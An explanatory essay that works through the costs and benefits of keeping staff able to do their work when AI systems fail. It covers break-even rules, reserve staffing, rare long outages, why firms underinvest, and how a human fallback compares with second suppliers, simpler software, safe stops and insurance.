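Some backups do not rely on people. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*, published in November 2025, announced £71 million to begin work on eLoran, a ground-based radio system that can supply position and time when satellite navigation fails. It cited research that a 24-hour loss of satellite navigation could cost the economy £1.4 billion. At that rate, an outage of about 73 minutes would cost £71 million. If eLoran prevented a tenth of the loss, it would recover the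 £71 million after about 12 hours of disruption.

That comparison understates the cost of eLoran, because the £71 million covers only the start of the programme and users will need suitable receivers. But people could not do this job at any price, because while a driver can read a map, nobody can supply by hand the timing signals that mobile networks use.

### The break-even rule

A fallback is worth keeping if

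N × S > C

where N is the number of disrupted days a year, S is the loss the fallback avoids on each of them, and C is its yearly cost.

Suppose a firm has 50 staff who each earn $100,000 a year and spend 10 percent of their time working without AI. The firm pays $500,000 a year for that time. Staff produce half as much without AI, so the practice costs $250,000 a year in lost output. If it saves $125,000 on each disrupted day, it breaks even at two disrupted days a year.

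The answer depends heavily on the assumed saving of $125,000 per disrupted day. That is more than six times what the firm pays these 50 people per working day, which is about $20,000. It is plausible if a disrupted day means contract penalties or lost customers. If the saving were only $20,000, the firm would need 12.5 disrupted days a year to justify the practice. The saving also has to include only the difference that practice makes, because people who had not practised would still get some work done.

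A programme can pass this test and still be too large. Suppose half as much practice costs $125,000 a year and saves $100,000 per disrupted day. The other half then costs the same but saves only $25,000 per disrupted day, so it breaks even only at five disrupted days a year. A firm that expects three would save $125,000 after costs with the full programme and $175,000 with the smaller one. Managers should therefore check whether the last hour of practice is worth its cost, as well as whether the whole programme is.

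### Skill without enough people

In the example above, AI doubles what each person produces. The table shows the same 50 staff and 10 percent of time with larger productivity gains from AI.

| Output with AI, compared with output without it | Yearly cost of practice | Share of normal work staff can do without AI | Extra staff needed to do all of it | Yearly pay for the extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
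| 2 times | $250,000 | 50% | 50 | $5 million |
| 4 times | $375,000 | 25% | 150 | $15 million |
| 10 times | $450,000 | 10% | 450 | $45 million |

As AI gets more productive, each hour of practice without it costs more in lost output, and the same staff can cover less of the work in an emergency. The practice costs given here are probably too low because they are based on the hourly wage, and a profitable firm earns more than that from an hour of AI-assisted work.

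If AI lets 50 people do the work of 200, they can do only a quarter of that work without it, even if they have kept their skills. A firm that normally handles 1,000 orders a day would handle 250. If practice made the staff a fifth faster, that would rise to 300. Working ten hours a day instead of eight would then raise it to 375, leaving 625 orders waiting at the end of the first day.

Hiring the other 150 people as a permanent reserve would rarely make sense. The reserve would cost $15 million a year. If the first 50 people save $125,000 a day and the extra 150 save $375,000, it breaks even only at 40 disrupted days a year. The true break-even point would be higher, because the first 50 would handle the most urgent orders and leave the less valuable ones to the reserve. Such a firm should decide in advance which 250 orders come first, who can refuse or postpone the rest, and what to tell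 those customers. Otherwise, when the AI fails, its most experienced people may spend the first morning arguing about priorities instead of handling orders.

A standby contract with an outside company costs less than a permanent reserve. It works well when one client needs help, but the contractor may have promised the same people to ten clients who all use the same AI supplier and would all need help at once if that supplier failed.

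### Long and rare failures

One disrupted day every year and one 20-day failure every 20 years both average one disrupted day a year, but they can justify different amounts of practice. If practice saved the firm with 50 staff $125,000 on every disrupted day, it would be worth $125,000 a year in either case, less than its annual cost of $250,000. But daily losses may grow during a long failure as customers lose patience. If practice saves $125,000 on each of the first five days and $400,000 on each of the other 15, it saves about $6.6 million over the whole failure. That averages $331,000 a year, which is more than the practice costs.

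That may exaggerate the benefit, because staff who had not practised would also relearn the work during those 20 days. A firm therefore has to judge whether losses grow faster than unpractised staff regain their skills. If the job takes a month to relearn, practice could be valuable for the whole 20 days, but if it takes two days, practice matters mostly at the start.

With these savings, the firm would break even only if such a failure happened at least once every 26 or 27 years. Even if it knows the savings, it has no good way to estimate the frequency. The outage registry used earlier covers 21 months. A firm that saw no 20-day failure in that time could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1.7 a year.

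Even a 20-year record gives only a rough estimate of how often long failures occur. Bae and colleagues cite a 20-year study that found 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals. Staff resolved all but three within hours. If long failures occur independently at a constant rate, three in 20 years is consistent with anywhere from one every 32 years to one every 2.3 years across the whole country. Of the 39 incidents, 44 percent affected several sites at once, so a hospital could not always count on its neighbours.

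The FAA had the same difficulty with its training rule. It identified 11 accidents in 22 years that the training might have prevented or made less serious. Airlines objected that accidents were becoming rarer, so past accidents were a poor guide to future ones. The agency replied that serious accidents still happened, and found that using only the last ten years of data raised the estimated benefit by about 17 percent.

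According to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*, the FAA estimated the benefit at $689 million. That is roughly twice the $314 million cost derived above, so the benefit would still slightly exceed the cost even if chance had made these accidents look twice as common as they really were. It was harder to judge how much the training would have helped in each accident, because nobody could rerun the flights with better-trained pilots.

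Failures of AI systems are harder to forecast than these accidents because the systems change every few months, firms give them more work, and attackers choose when to strike. A firm might do better to work out how often a long failure would have to happen for practice to be worth its cost, and then ask whether it would bet that such failures will happen less often than that.

### Why firms may keep too little

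A firm that compares only its own costs and savings leaves out harm to others. Suppose that $50,000 of the $125,000 saved each day goes to the firm and the rest to its customers. Practice is then worth paying for at two or more disrupted days a year if everyone's losses count, but only at five or more if the firm counts just its own. A firm may invest something even if it bears only a small share of the harm. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation starts to invest once it bears between 3.4 and 6.1 percent of the harm, depending on how long interruptions last.

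The gap is probably widest when many firms fail together. If one insurer's AI fails, its customers can switch to a rival, so the insurer loses business and the customers lose relatively little. When every insurer's AI fails at once, customers have nowhere to go, so each insurer loses fewer of them even though the public suffers more. An insurer that could still work by hand might win many customers during the outage, which is some incentive to prepare, but it could serve only as many as its staff could handle.

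Trained workers can also leave. In the example, each person receives $5,000 worth of practice a year, so someone who leaves after three years takes about $15,000 worth with them. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm would not pay for training that is equally useful to other employers. As *Managing the Human Fallback* explains, workers would pay for it by accepting lower wages while they trained, and would earn more afterwards. Later economists found that firms may pay for some of this training if wages rise less than skill does.

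Becker's argument may not apply well to the skill of working without AI. If most employers expect staff to use AI all day, they may pay nothing extra for that skill, so workers have little reason to accept lower wages to learn it, and rivals are unlikely to poach them for it. The firm would still lose its investment in training whenever someone left for another reason. FAA economists assumed that about 5 percent of airline pilots leave each year, and a firm with higher turnover would have to replace its trained staff more often.

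Price competition adds to the problem. A rival without a fallback saves the $250,000, which is 5 percent of the example firm's payroll, and can charge less. Customers may not realize what they are giving up. Bauer points out that once an AI system writes as well as an expert, a fluent report no longer shows how competent its signers are. A large customer could ask for the results of the supplier's last exercise without AI, or write a penalty for disruption into the contract, but a household choosing an insurer can do neither.

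*Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that many firms would recognise the problem and still have reasons not to pay for a remedy. Some of those firms may be right, because a small human reserve is sensible if an interruption would do little harm or another backup is cheaper.

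### When practice and takeover do harm

Practice on real cases can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year with an AI system that gets 2 percent of them wrong. People working alone get 5 percent wrong if they have practised and 10 percent if they have not. If staff practise on a tenth of the year's cases, they make 300 more errors than the system would have made. On a day when the system is unavailable, staff can handle about 200 cases, and having practised prevents ten errors among them. The system would have to be unavailable for 30 days a year for practice to prevent as many errors as it causes.

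Practising without AI can cause serious harm when the cases are patients. If AI helped a clinic's doctors as much as it did in the pooled colonoscopy trials, doctors practising without it on 100 patients would find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study gained nothing measurable from AI, so practising without it might have done their patients very little harm. A clinic should measure how much AI helps its own doctors before setting aside patients for practice.

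Staff can also practise on past cases with known answers. That still takes time, but no customer receives a worse decision. Simulators serve the same purpose in aviation. With few exceptions, the FAA requires them for practising stalls and similar emergencies, because trying these in a real aircraft "presents significant safety risks".

Another option is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Managing the Human Fallback* notes that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Customers still benefit from the AI's answer, but this practice doesn't prepare people for a day when other tools and records are missing along with the AI.

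Taking over can also do harm if the AI is still better than the people. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*, doctors with access to a language model did not diagnose better than doctors without it, although the model did well by itself. For the firm above, a fault that raised the AI's error rate from 2 to 4 percent would be worth fixing, but handing every case to people who get 5 percent wrong would make things worse. If an attacker is choosing the errors, a low average error rate does not mean the harm is small, because a single false approval of a large payment could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

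This objection is strong in work where AI clearly outperforms people on ordinary days, as it may in driving. But it doesn't rule out keeping people who practise on simulators or old cases and take over only when the AI is unusable.

### What other backups cover

The table compares a human fallback with four alternatives.

| Backup | Outage at one AI supplier | Failure at several AI suppliers | Known attack on the AI system | Silent failure |
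|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fallback | Covers as much work as the staff can do | Covers the same amount, unless staff need other systems that have failed | Covers the same amount, minus time spent checking past work | Helps once somebody notices |
| Second AI supplier | Covers most work, if the firm has tested it | Little help if both suppliers fail | Helps if the attack works on only one of the two | Comparing the two systems' answers can reveal some errors |
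| Simpler software | Covers tasks that fixed rules can do | Covers the same tasks if it runs independently | Resists instructions hidden in text, but may have other flaws | Can flag answers that break its rules |
| Safe stop | Avoids rushed mistakes, but work waits | Work waits, possibly for weeks | Prevents further harmful actions | Helps once somebody notices |
| Insurance | Pays for covered losses | Pays up to the policy's limit | Pays unless the policy excludes it | Pays if the firm can prove the loss |

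None of these backups deals with silent failures by itself, and people can miss them even when looking at the evidence. Bae and colleagues describe an exercise in Germany in which 20 intensive care nurses worked with patient monitors showing manipulated readings. Only about 60 percent recognised that something was wrong. A second AI system can continuously compare its answers with the first system's, but it will miss errors that both make.

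A second supplier also greatly reduces the disruption that people have to cover. By the earlier estimate, if Anthropic and OpenAI failed independently, both would be degraded at the same time for about 27 hours a year. Only six or seven of those hours would fall within a 40-hour working week if failures were spread evenly. The 50-person programme needs two full days of disruption a year to pay for itself, so ordinary outages alone would not justify it at a firm that could switch suppliers. The remaining reasons to keep people able to take over would be attacks, long shared failures and work that neither supplier does well. However, Thoughtworks warns that automatic switching between models makes a system more complex, and considers it worthwhile only in some settings.

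Simpler software can be a very cheap backup for some tasks. Thoughtworks suggests going back to ordinary keyword search when an AI search tool fails, and telling users that the advanced features are offline. Nobody needs to practise for that, but keyword search can't write a reply to an angry customer or decide whether a disputed claim is valid.

A safe stop works best when waiting does little harm. Designing a system to stop safely by itself, as with the newer reactors, can also reduce the staff it needs. The new American reactor rules allow smaller operating staffs, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. Designing systems this way moves much of the cost from wages to engineering, and the engineers have to be right about which failures the design can handle.

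Insurance can keep a firm solvent after a failure, but it doesn't get the work done, and it may not pay out. Bauer reports that insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies in January 2026. Specialised AI liability cover appeared at about the same time, with limits in the tens of millions for each organisation. An insurer would probably be wary of covering a failure that hit thousands of its customers on the same day, which is when firms would most want the money.

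Most of these backups take time to arrange. The UK government's procurement notice for eLoran lists contract dates from April 2027 to the end of 2030, so the system may not protect anyone for years. Training people can also take years, but a firm whose staff still know the work can start keeping them in practice now. If it waits until they have left or forgotten how to do the work, it will have to build a fallback from scratch, and the yearly cost of practice will no longer be a fair estimate of what the fallback will cost.

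A firm that already has another backup should count only what people add to it. Suppose the firm with 50 staff can buy simpler software for $50,000 a year that would save $100,000 of the $125,000 on each disrupted day. Practice would then save only the remaining $25,000 a day, so it would need ten disrupted days a year to break even instead of two. If the software's fixed rules could do almost none of the work, as with disputed claims, practice would still break even at close to two days.
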